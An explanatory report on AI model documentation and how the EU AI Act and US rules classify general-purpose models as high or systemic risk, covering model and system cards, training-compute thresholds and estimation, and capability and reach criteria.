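# Ethical and Risk Content in AI Model Documentation, and How to Decide Which General-Purpose Models Count as High Risk

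## What model documentation is, and what "high risk" means for a general-purpose model

Model documentation is the developer's written account of what an AI model can do, how it performed in tests, what harm it may cause and what the developer has done about that harm. The hardest cases are general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into many products. People who design, write or check documents on such models have to decide which models to class as high risk, which brings heavier duties, and which ethical questions, risks and safeguards the documents should cover.

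### The documents and their readers

A model card is a short structured document on one model, covering its uses, limits, test results and ethical considerations. A system card is longer. It describes a model as people use it, inside a product with filters, usage rules and monitoring, and reports the safety tests. Both are usually public. The provider, meaning the company or person that develops a model and makes it available, also keeps a technical file for regulators, which is usually not public. Article 53 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, requires providers to keep this file. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), providers "must document technical information about the model".

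The typical reader of a model card is a downstream developer, someone who builds a product on another provider's model. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) notes that these readers often want evidence that their own product will comply with laws and standards. They are deciding whether to use the model in their product, and with what extra precautions. System cards attract a wider readership of business customers, researchers, journalists and policymakers, who want to judge whether a release is safe enough and what the provider has left for others to deal with. The blogger thezvi wrote in *GPT 5.5*, a review of an OpenAI model, that "the system or model card is where we start", and complained that OpenAI's was thin compared with Anthropic's. An official reading a technical file has the narrower task of deciding whether the provider has done what the law requires, and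 whether to ask for more or step in.

A document's name is a poor guide to its contents. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as publishers of system cards. Microsoft's Transparency Notes serve much the same purpose, and Google still uses the name "model card" for Gemini. Anthropic (2026) also publishes short summaries alongside its system cards. The summary for Claude Sonnet 5.5 refers readers to Section 8 of the full system card for the model's capabilities.

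### The 2019 model card

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) introduced the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, which they presented at a conference in January 2019. They were responding to cases like that of commercial face-recognition software, which made far more errors on darker-skinned women. Such errors had come to light only after the products were in use and the people affected had complained. They proposed a record of one or two pages in nine sections, centred on test results for separate groups of people and for combinations of groups, such as older women.

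Their two worked examples were models that each did one task. The first detected smiles in photographs, and the breakdown showed that it wrongly labelled older men as smiling much more often than it did other groups. The second scored online comments for toxicity. Its first version performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and a later version did better. A developer can list the intended and unsuitable uses of such narrow models in a few lines. The toxicity card, for instance, ruled out fully automated moderation.

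"Ethical Considerations" was the eighth of the nine sections. The paper offered five questions that a developer "may want to explore" there:

- whether the model uses sensitive data
- whether it bears on matters such as health or safety
- what the developers did to reduce risk
- what harms may follow, for whom, how probable and how large
- which uses are especially fraught

All of this was optional, and developers who could not determine the harms only had to say that they were unknown. The worked examples contained little on ethics. The smile-detector card stated that the faces belonged to celebrities and that the developers had inferred no new information about them. The toxicity card listed five values, including privacy and inclusivity, and stated that the model did not use a user's history. Neither card estimated the likelihood or size of any harm. Puhlfürß and colleagues suspect that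 treating ethics loosely, at the end of the document, helps explain why published cards still give so little detail on it.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a model card's quality depends on the integrity of the people who write it, and they did not expect standards to prevent misleading cards any time soon. They also hoped that people affected by a model would use its card to seek remedies. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) records the concern that such documents serve practitioners and regulators better than they serve the people affected.

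### From the model to the system

The next change came from companies whose products combined many models. In February 2022, Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) introduced a pilot document on how Instagram ranks the posts in a user's feed. Meta argued that a card on one model doesn't adequately describe what a product does. The same image classifier may help flag harmful content in one system and recommend posts in another, with different consequences for users. *Prescriptive and Descriptive Approaches to Machine-Learning Transparency* (2022) similarly notes that a system often includes several models, plus parts that are not machine learning, such as the interface through which a person reviews the output.

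Chatbots made the point more pressing, because much of their safety lies outside the model. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) treated usage policies, access controls and abuse monitoring as part of the system. It compared an early version of the model, which had minimal safeguards, with the launched version to show what the safeguards had changed. Sidhpurwala and colleagues repeat a common comparison of the model to an engine, which needs the rest of the car to go anywhere.

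Meta warned that its systems change constantly, which makes any system card provisional, and that too much detail could help attackers. A system card also can't fully cover a model that anyone can download, because whoever downloads the model decides which filters and monitoring, if any, to put around it.

### Hazard, severity, likelihood, mitigation, residual risk

Suppose a bank buys a CV-screening tool that a developer built on a general-purpose model. The model tends to rank people with a career gap below equally qualified people without one. That tendency is the hazard, meaning the source of possible harm. The harm is that a good candidate never gets an interview.

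Severity is how bad a harm is, including how many people it affects and whether anyone can undo it. Likelihood is how probable the harm is. For example, the developer might test the tool and find that it wrongly rejects 8 in every 100 qualified applicants with a career gap, compared with 3 in 100 without one. EU law defines risk as the probability of a harm together with its severity, according to the European Commission's *Article 3* page.

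A mitigation is a measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe. The developer might hide employment dates from the model, which might reduce wrongful rejections among people with an employment gap from 8 in 100 to 4. The bank might let rejected applicants ask for a human review, which doesn't change the error rate but makes each error easier to correct. The risk that remains after both measures is called the residual risk.

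A model's release often depends on its residual risk. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), the company could deploy only models that scored "medium" or below after mitigation.

### Why the label fits a general-purpose model badly

The provider of the underlying model had none of the numbers in the CV example, which all came from the tool, the applicants and the bank's procedures. Likelihood and severity both depend on how the model is used. The same model may draft birthday poems for one customer and sort job applicants for another, and a risk rating that fits the poems would not suit the hiring. The provider also does not know every use, because customers build products that they never describe to it, and other companies then adapt those products.

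Providers know something about how their models will be used. They advertise them for particular kinds of work, write the terms of use, and in many cases can see at least some of what customers do with their services. EU law also defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which a provider ought to expect, as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. A general-purpose provider can foresee that employers will use a chatbot to sort CVs, but it cannot measure the error rate of a tool that does not exist yet.

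Some dangers, though, depend much less on context. When OpenAI tested GPT-4 for harmful content, it focused on areas that "pose the potential for harm regardless of the context", such as advice on planning attacks. A provider can test for these dangers itself before release because they come from what the model can do. Unfair hiring, by contrast, depends on the product built with the model and on how the employer uses it.

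### The EU's two labels

The AI Act makes roughly this distinction, regulating AI systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025).

"High-risk" is a label for systems, meaning working applications such as the CV tool, and it depends on how the system is used. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview places high-risk uses on the second of four levels, below prohibited practices and above uses with limited or minimal risk. A system can count as high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, for example in robot-assisted surgery, or because its use is on a list of sensitive uses, which includes sorting CVs, scoring exams and deciding who can have a loan. After an amendment in 2026, the duties for the listed uses start on 2 December 2027 and those for regulated products on 2 August 2028.

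For general-purpose models, the heavier class is called "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", or systemic-risk model for short. A risk is legally systemic if it meets three conditions. It must be specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must significantly affect the EU market, either through the model's reach (how many people or businesses use it) or through actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, rights or society. It must also be able to spread widely through the products that depend on the model.

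Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, a model enters the class if it has high-impact capabilities. The law presumes that it does if its training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it) is above a certain amount. The Commission can also decide that a model has capabilities "or an impact equivalent" to these, which could cover a less capable model with a very large number of users.

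An AI product can involve a high-risk system, a systemic-risk model, or both. A CV tool built on a small, ordinary model is a high-risk system, but its model does not pose systemic risk under the rules. A poetry app can run on one of the most advanced models, which does carry the systemic-risk label, without being a high-risk system. If the CV tool uses that advanced model, both sets of duties apply, with the tool's developer responsible for the system and the model's provider responsible for the model. AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, have no separate category, but the European Commission holds that the rules for systems and the rules for models both extend to them.

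### The drafts of 2022 and 2023

This division came late. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI by use and had no rules for general-purpose AI. In December 2022, days after the release of ChatGPT, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted a position that would have applied the high-risk requirements to any general-purpose system that might be used for a high-risk purpose. The Commission would have adapted those requirements later. Providers would have been exempt if, in good faith, they excluded all high-risk uses in their instructions.

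The requirements were written for systems with a known purpose. A provider can manage risks and test accuracy for a CV tool, but it is hard to say what either would mean for a system that might do anything. Almost any capable model might be used in hiring or lending, so the rule would have covered nearly all of them, though providers could easily avoid it through the exclusion clause. In June 2023 the European Parliament instead proposed separate duties for what it called foundation models, whatever their use. France, Germany and Italy objected that autumn and asked for codes of conduct in place of binding rules on models. The compromise of December 2023 kept binding duties for all general-purpose models and reserved the heavier ones for those with systemic risk.

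The older idea has not quite disappeared, because a chatbot is itself a general-purpose *system*, and systems can still be high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider that presents such a system as suitable for almost anything must consistently limit or exclude high-risk uses. Otherwise, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, and the system as high-risk. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising promoted them. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as in effect a presumption against broadly marketed systems, and warns that it "may set a high bar". The wording seems to support that reading, though the guidelines are not binding and the Commission still called them a draft in September 2026.

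A system's intended purpose depends on what the provider states in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation, and a published model card could plausibly count as well. Listing recruitment as a use may therefore help to put the system in the high-risk class. A company that repurposes a general-purpose system that is not high risk for a high-risk use may also take on the provider's duties for it.

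### The order of the work

The first step is to classify the model and any system that the provider sells with it, because the class determines how much the law requires. The second is to cover the legal minimum, which is the content that the provider must supply. The writer then chooses the ethical criteria and the risk types. Ethical criteria are values, such as fairness or privacy, turned into questions that the document must answer. Risk types are categories of possible harm, such as discrimination or help with cyberattacks. After that, the provider rates each risk, documents the mitigations and the residual risk, and has someone check the result. In practice the order varies a little, because a test may reveal a risk that nobody had listed, and a new product or a change in marketing can require the provider to revisit the classification.

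## Classifying models by training compute

The EU's main test for the more strictly regulated class of general-purpose models is the amount of computation used to train them. Regulators would prefer to measure danger directly, but they cannot test a model before it exists. Developers, however, know roughly how much computation they will use before training begins. Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that training compute is currently the most suitable measure for finding models that deserve scrutiny, because it rises with capability and risk, developers can estimate it early, and outsiders can verify it.

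Training compute is linked to capability, but only loosely. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) cite data on 231 language models, where larger training runs went with better prediction of the next word. They describe compute as a weak guide to average scores across many tasks and an unreliable one to any single task. Heim co-wrote both this study and Heim and Koessler's paper of the same title, so the two are not independent support for the idea. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, published the study in October 2025 as one of six on general-purpose models, but the study does not represent the Commission's position.

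Outside checking also has limits. Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator could compare a provider's figures with the records of the cloud company that rented out the chips. But about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need help from other governments or the companies.

### Estimating the total

A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it, and tokens are the words or pieces of words that it learns from. The usual estimate for a language model is:

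C = 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. N is the number of parameters active for each token, and D is the number of tokens in the training run.

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training performs on each active parameter for each token. Two come from predicting the token, when the model multiplies the parameter by an incoming number and adds the result to a running total. About four more come from working backwards through the model to find how each parameter contributed to the error, which takes one calculation for the parameters and another for the signals that pass between layers.

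Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from 2024, on 15.6 trillion tokens. The model uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, so the estimate is 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, lists the same figure. The formula leaves out some of the computation used to relate words across a text, which grows with the text's length. Erben and colleagues included it and got 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, about 7% more. The gap would be wider for a model trained mainly on very long texts.

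DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its estimated training compute is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Using all 671 billion parameters in the formula would give 6 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model far above the EU's line for systemic risk. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has a similar design, with a trillion parameters in total.

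| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |

These figures cover only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Later stages used to add very little compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that one of them, fine-tuning on example answers, added about 1% for Llama 3.1 405B. But DeepSeek used about 20% of the total compute on later training for R1, the reasoning model it built on V3. Relying on pre-training compute alone is therefore becoming riskier, especially for a model just below a legal threshold.

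A provider can also estimate training compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they reached. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips for Llama 3.1 405B, each with a peak of nearly 10^15 operations a second. If they ran at 40% of peak, the middle of the usual range, 3.8 × 10^25 operations would take about 67 days. That is within the two to four months that Erben and colleagues give as typical for a large model.

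The two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average across 23 models with enough published detail. Erben and colleagues propose that providers report both. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow providers to use any method they judge accurate to within 30%, as long as they document their assumptions.

### The lines at 10^23, 10^25 and 10^26

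Under the EU's lower threshold, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose 10^23 because developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data, and the AI Act's preamble mentions a billion parameters as a sign of generality. The draft set the threshold at 10^22, according to *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, a commentary by the law firm Bird & Bird. The Commission raised it after concluding that several of its smaller reference models were academic or non-profit research projects, and therefore poor examples of what the law should cover.

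The amount of training data can matter more than the size of the model. One of the Commission's examples has 3.8 billion parameters and falls below the threshold, at 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another has 600 million parameters but exceeds it, at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because its developer trained it on about eleven times as many tokens.

This threshold is only indicative. A model that only transcribes speech isn't general-purpose, even if it was trained with 10^24 FLOP, and neither is one that only plays chess or forecasts the weather. A model below the threshold can still count as general-purpose if it is unusually versatile.

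The 10^25 threshold is in the Act itself and has much heavier consequences. The law presumes that a model above it has high-impact capabilities, which puts the model in the systemic-risk class. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. Notification can be due before training starts, since developers have to reserve so much computing in advance. The notification should give the estimate to two significant figures, for example 2.3 × 10^25, and explain the method.

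A provider can contest the presumption by showing that its model does not match the most advanced ones. The European Commission puts the burden of proof on the provider, whose duties continue while the Commission considers the case. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have made the model safe, because it regards safeguards as a way of managing the risk that put the model in the class. It accepts that the standard for "most advanced" changes each year. As the largest training runs grow, a provider whose model is just above the threshold should find its case easier to make.

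American rules have tended to set the threshold at 10^26. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used that figure, as did the AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export controls from January 2025. According to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the framework used the threshold to identify "controlled models". The Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025 and announced in May that it would rescind the framework. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, adopted the same figure and includes later fine-tuning in the total. None of the three models in the table comes close to 10^26.

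The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but apparently left the compute thresholds unchanged. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary from the end of that month, lists no change to them and gives 10^23 as the current figure for general-purpose models. The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold through secondary legislation, and it can revise its non-binding guidelines whenever it sees a need.

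### What counts towards the total

Developers now train models in many stages, often with help from other models, so a model's total training compute depends on what they count. For the 10^23 threshold, the European Commission counts only compute that directly changes the model's parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, the general rule is that a provider should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities.

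Training compute includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training material made by an AI model, unless that data is publicly accessible. Discarded data counts too, so a provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute used to generate all 100.

The guidelines do not discuss by name reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the developer strengthens whatever earned a high score. The compute used to update the parameters clearly counts. The compute used for the attempts probably counts too, because the attempts contribute to the model's capabilities and closely resemble private synthetic data. Excluding it could greatly reduce the total. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to generate each move and only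 about 10^11 to learn from it.

When a provider merges models, it adds up their training compute. Merging two separately trained models of 6 × 10^24 FLOP each would give a total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold although neither original was. Erben and colleagues warn that merging usually adds less capability than this sum suggests. If the models were built from the same base model, Erben and colleagues would count the base model's compute only once.

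The Commission's examples of computing that a provider may leave out include:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave)
- experiments that helped only by teaching the staff something
- training a larger "parent" model whose outputs then train the model in question
- training separate models that score answers during reinforcement learning

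Erben and colleagues would go further and leave out all synthetic data that a developer could reuse for other models. An auditor often can't tell which model generated a dataset, or how many samples the developer threw away. But they acknowledge that synthetic data is listed in the Act's preamble as something to count, so a provider would be unwise to leave such data out.

The Commission also counts compute used to develop a model after release, because it treats all later development by the same provider as part of the same model's lifecycle. A provider whose model starts below 10^25 FLOP should therefore keep monitoring the total.

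### When a modifier becomes the provider

Many companies adapt models that others have trained. Under the European Commission's one-third rule, such a company becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

A third of Llama 3.1 405B's training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A company would have to train the whole model on another 5.2 trillion tokens to use that much. A maker of recruitment software that fine-tuned the model on a billion tokens of job applications would use about 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly one five-thousandth of that third. For DeepSeek-V3, a third of the training compute is about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

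Companies that do not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. This is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it is an ordinary general-purpose model.

If the original model was an ordinary one, the new provider of the modified model has to document only its own changes, including any new training data. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the modified one is too, and the new provider must notify the Commission and take on the duties of that class.

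This should rarely happen. The European Commission's *General FAQ* refers to "exceptional circumstances". The law firm Pinsent Masons reported in 2025 that the AI Office, which enforces these rules, knew of no existing modification large enough to trigger the systemic-risk duties. The Commission describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

The one-third rule may also be too lenient, because a modest amount of extra training can greatly change a model. The later training that turned DeepSeek-V3 into R1, a much stronger reasoner, used about 20% of the two models' combined training compute, or a quarter of the original amount. If another company had done that training, it would not have become the provider under the rule. Compute is only an indicator of whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which is the underlying test, so a company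 in this position would do well to record why it thinks its changes are minor.

### How many models are above each line

Detailed public counts stop in mid-2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP in May 2025. Epoch AI also listed 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that it thought were below that threshold but could not rule out. The 33 included GPT-4, Llama 3.1 405B and several versions of Claude and Gemini.

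Only nine of the 33 models have compute estimates that Epoch AI rates as high-precision. Many developers no longer publish parameter or token counts, so Epoch AI often estimated compute from a model's test scores. When tested on models with known compute, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An outsider's estimate of 1.6 × 10^25, such as the one for Claude 3 Opus, is therefore too imprecise to show whether a model is above the threshold.

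The first model that Epoch AI placed above 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, at about 4.6 × 10^26. Epoch AI also placed Claude Opus 4 above 10^26 but called that estimate speculative.

The numbers today are almost certainly higher, because the compute used to train leading models had been growing four- to fivefold a year. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 (10 in its low scenario and 80 in its high one) and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028. The two projections use different definitions of what counts as a model, so they are not directly comparable.

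### Distillation, cheaper training and longer reasoning

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. Suppose a large model with 400 billion active parameters generates 5 trillion tokens of private text, and the developer uses them to train a model with 20 billion parameters. Training the small model takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Generating the text takes about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, at two operations per parameter per token, since the large model isn't being trained at that stage. The developer must count both, and the total is less than half of 10^25 FLOP. The developer does not have to count the compute used to train the large model, which is perhaps 10^26 FLOP or more.

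It is less clear how much of a large model's ability carries over to a small one. Erben and colleagues describe a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 45% to 68% after training on high-quality synthetic data, which took only about 2% more compute. They add that small models still seem to lack the flexibility of large ones across different subjects. A developer can get a small model to pass a particular test much more easily than to match everything a large model does.

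Training a model to a given level of capability also takes less compute as developers find better methods and data. DeepSeek-V3, which Erben and colleagues cite as a recent example, took only a third of the compute at which the EU's presumption starts. If the threshold stays fixed, the models just below it will become more capable every year.

A regulator would therefore have to keep lowering the threshold to catch every model with a certain level of ability, and would end up including many older models. If it wanted to examine only the leading models, it would have to keep raising the threshold. Erben and colleagues favour this second approach, with a threshold that picks out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They think 10^25 already catches older models that probably pose no systemic risk, and they recommend 10^26, with a review twice a year. If Epoch AI's central projection is right,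 even 10^26 will catch more than 20 models by the start of 2027, which is a good argument for regular reviews whatever the starting figure.

Developers can also get better answers by using more compute when the model runs. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 work through many intermediate steps before they answer, and that compute doesn't count towards the training total. Erben and colleagues reply that users and downstream developers choose these techniques, so the techniques fall outside a rule for the companies that train models. This isn't very convincing for o1, because OpenAI itself used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason at length. The compute for that training does count, as long as the developer adds it up properly.

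Longer reasoning also makes it harder to detect developers who underreport training compute. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators investigate models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. But a reasoning model may perform that well even when its compute is reported accurately, which is why Epoch AI does not estimate the training compute of such models from their test scores.

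A broader complaint is that compute thresholds tie the law to one way of building AI. The CERRE think-tank paper *Technological neutrality at the heart of effective AI regulation* warns that they may lock in particular technologies and business models while failing to capture the true level of risk. Erben and colleagues concede part of this. They expect any definition of training compute to encourage designs that technically comply but avoid its purpose, and they worry that developers will drop promising methods that need a lot of computing.

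### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of the thresholds do not dispute that compute is a poor measure of danger. Heim and Koessler want regulators to use it as a first filter to find the models worth examining, and to leave the judgement about risk to closer study. On this view, a threshold that misclassifies some models can still be useful, just as a cheap medical screening test is useful before a more expensive one.

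Erben and colleagues make a similar argument in their reply to computer scientist Sara Hooker's 2024 critique of compute thresholds. Hooker argued that small models increasingly outperform larger ones, and that neither the 10^25 nor the 10^26 threshold has a clear scientific basis. Erben and colleagues agree that regulators should explain their choice of threshold better. On small models, they answer that the law has another way to cover a model with dangerous abilities.

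The filter argument works well for harmless models above the compute threshold. Their providers must run tests and write documents that turn out to be unnecessary, and they can ask the Commission to remove the model from the systemic-risk class. EU law uses the threshold as more than a filter, since the full set of systemic-risk duties applies as soon as a model crosses it, but much of the required work is the closer study that Heim and Koessler have in mind.

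The argument is much weaker for a dangerous model below the compute threshold. The compute rule doesn't require its provider to notify anyone, so the closer study may never start. The EU then depends on the Commission noticing the model and designating it on other grounds.

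## Classifying models by capability, reach and developer size

Under the AI Act, the Commission can also place a model below 10^25 FLOP in the systemic-risk class because of its capabilities or number of users. California and New York have added developer size as a test. These tests identify some models that a compute threshold misses, but the information they require is harder to get. Some of it also comes later, since nobody can benchmark a model or count its users until it exists.

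### Capability

Under Article 51 of the Act, a model belongs in the systemic-risk class if "appropriate technical tools and methodologies" show that it has high-impact capabilities. The Act doesn't name those tools. The European Commission can specify them in secondary legislation, but had not done so when it published its guidelines in July 2025. The Commission says that without such rules, only the compute thresholds oblige a provider to notify it. If a model trained with little compute matched the world's most capable models, it would legally be in the class from that moment, but its provider would have no official test to determine this.

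When the Commission designates a model itself, it has to consider the criteria in the EU AI Act's *Annex XIII*:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or a substitute such as the cost, time or energy of training
- the types of input and output, including unusual ones such as biological sequences
- benchmark results and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use
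- the model's impact on the EU market through its reach
- the number of registered end-users

Apart from one figure on reach, the annex sets no weights or thresholds. The Commission makes an overall assessment. This lets it classify a model as high risk when the danger is one nobody foresaw, but it also means a provider can't tell in advance whether its model qualifies.

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) try to supply the missing test in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, another of the Joint Research Centre's six studies. They collected the results of 33 models on four public benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects), GPQA-diamond (science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour), MATH-level-5 (the hardest tier of a set of mathematics problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). A full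 version of the test would add longer tasks in which the model works as an agent.

They combined the results with principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum along which the models differ most. First they put the four benchmarks on a common scale, so that a benchmark with widely spread results wouldn't dominate. The method then produced one weight for each benchmark. The resulting sum accounted for 69% of the variation between models, and they interpret it as general capability:

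Score = 3.27G + 2.60P + 2.30M + 1.98H − 5.25

G is the model's score on GPQA-diamond, P on MMLU-Pro, M on MATH-level-5 and H on HumanEval, each as a fraction between 0 and 1. The weights differ mainly because they also correct for differences in how widely scores vary on each benchmark. On the common scale, each benchmark contributes about a quarter of the combined score.

The cut-off is the score of a reference model that the regulator considers borderline. Hobbhahn and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 0.99, for illustration. They thought OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would be more realistic by July 2025, and a regulator starting today would need an even newer model.

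DeepSeek-V3 got 76.3%, 55.1%, 66.2% and 88.4% on the four benchmarks, giving it a score of about 1.8, well above the cut-off. Llama 3.1 405B scored 0.52, which is below the cut-off. With GPT-4o as the reference, the EU's compute threshold would misclassify both models, because DeepSeek-V3 is well below that threshold and Llama 3.1 405B is well above it.

The exact scores deserve little trust, though. Hobbhahn and colleagues call the exercise a proof of concept with many known failures. DeepSeek-R1, the stronger reasoning model built on V3, scored −2.66, near the bottom, because it kept running out of tokens before answering. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, is listed at 73% on the hardest mathematics problems, against 48% for GPT-4o. The 73% is almost certainly a mistake or one of the values that the researchers filled in statistically. A regulator that relied on such results could miss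 a very capable model because someone had set up the test badly.

The ranking was fairly stable. Leaving out any one benchmark produced an order that had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.93 with the original, where 1 means an identical order. But a small change in score could still affect how a model close to the threshold is classified. Mistral Large scored 0.94, just below GPT-4o, and another 1.6 percentage points on GPQA-diamond would have closed the gap.

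Hobbhahn and colleagues propose testing models in stages to keep costs down. A model that scored below 65% on MMLU-Pro would be ruled out immediately, as GPT-4o mini would have been with 63%. The rest would take GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, with illustrative minimums of 40% and 45%, and only those that passed would take the expensive agent tests. The regulator would update the benchmarks and the cut-off every six months and retire a benchmark once the top three models came within a percentage point of the maximum.

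A provider could try to stay out of the class by deliberately scoring low on benchmarks. The study argues that low scores would hurt its business, since customers look at the same benchmarks. This probably deters a company that sells its model on general ability, but works less well for one that sells to a few customers who run their own tests. The study also proposes banning training on the test questions and letting the regulator's result override the provider's if the regulator's is much higher using the same methods.

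A general capability score also doesn't measure danger. A model with middling results on academic questions might be very good at finding flaws in software, and the four benchmarks wouldn't show it. Hobbhahn and colleagues therefore propose their method only as a way to find the most advanced models, and leave open whether it is suitable for deciding which models pose systemic risk.

### Reach

The preamble of the EU AI Act treats a large impact on the EU market due to a model's reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities. Under Annex XIII, the Commission must presume such an impact once the provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. That isn't many for a popular model, as the EU has tens of millions of businesses.

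This presumption is much weaker than the one for compute. It settles only one of the seven criteria, and a provider doesn't have to notify anyone when it reaches 10,000 business customers. The model enters the class only if the Commission designates it.

Reach alone may not be enough to classify a model as posing systemic risk. Article 51 refers to capabilities "or an impact" equivalent to those of the leading models, which suggests that it is enough. But the definition of systemic risk covers only risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and the European Commission relies on that wording when it lets providers argue that a weaker model poses no systemic risk. The provider of a popular but unexceptional model would surely make the same argument, and only the EU's Court of Justice could settle it.

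In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, also written for the Joint Research Centre, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) argue for using reach anyway. Their main concern is bias, by which they mean a model's tendency to select or frame information in a particular way. A chatbot might lean against AI regulation whenever someone asks about it, repeat gender stereotypes in its stories, assume American customs, or give misleading answers on climate change. The effect on one user may be trivial, but if millions of people use the same model, small effects in the same direction could shift public opinion.

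A model doesn't have to be especially capable, or misused, to cause this harm, which comes from ordinary conversations. Röttger and colleagues accept that reach alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but they think these milder harms are "almost certainly materialising right now". They base this on the huge number of users and a plausible mechanism. They did not measure whether any model has changed what people believe.

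They define reach as the number of people who interact with a model directly. Someone who reads an AI-written article doesn't count, because otherwise a major model would reach nearly everyone on the internet. They propose three monthly counts, each limited to people in the EU:

- registered users who send more than a set number of requests through an app or website
- internet addresses that do the same, where users don't have to register
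- customers who send more than a set number of requests through an API, the connection that lets other software use the model

The minimum number of requests should be above one, to exclude people who try the model once, but low enough to include casual users.

API counts are the hardest to interpret, because one customer may be a company whose own app has a million users. Röttger and colleagues therefore propose that every company offering a model report its own users, whether or not it developed the model. This would also cover models that anyone can download, whose developers can't see who uses them. Some people would be counted twice, but the researchers expect the effect to be negligible. They reject download figures because these don't show how many people use a model, and surveys because most people know they use ChatGPT but not which model is behind it.

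A company would have to report once its general-purpose models had thousands of users in total, a threshold they expect would cover hundreds of companies. Reach would count towards systemic risk only for models with millions of users. Since there are no good public figures yet, they suggest collecting reports for several months before fixing either threshold.

Röttger and colleagues treat each dated version as a separate model, so a company's user count would start again from zero when it moved its users to a new version. A regulator that wanted to use reach would do better to treat a provider's later development of a model as part of the same model, as the European Commission does, and add up the users of all the versions.

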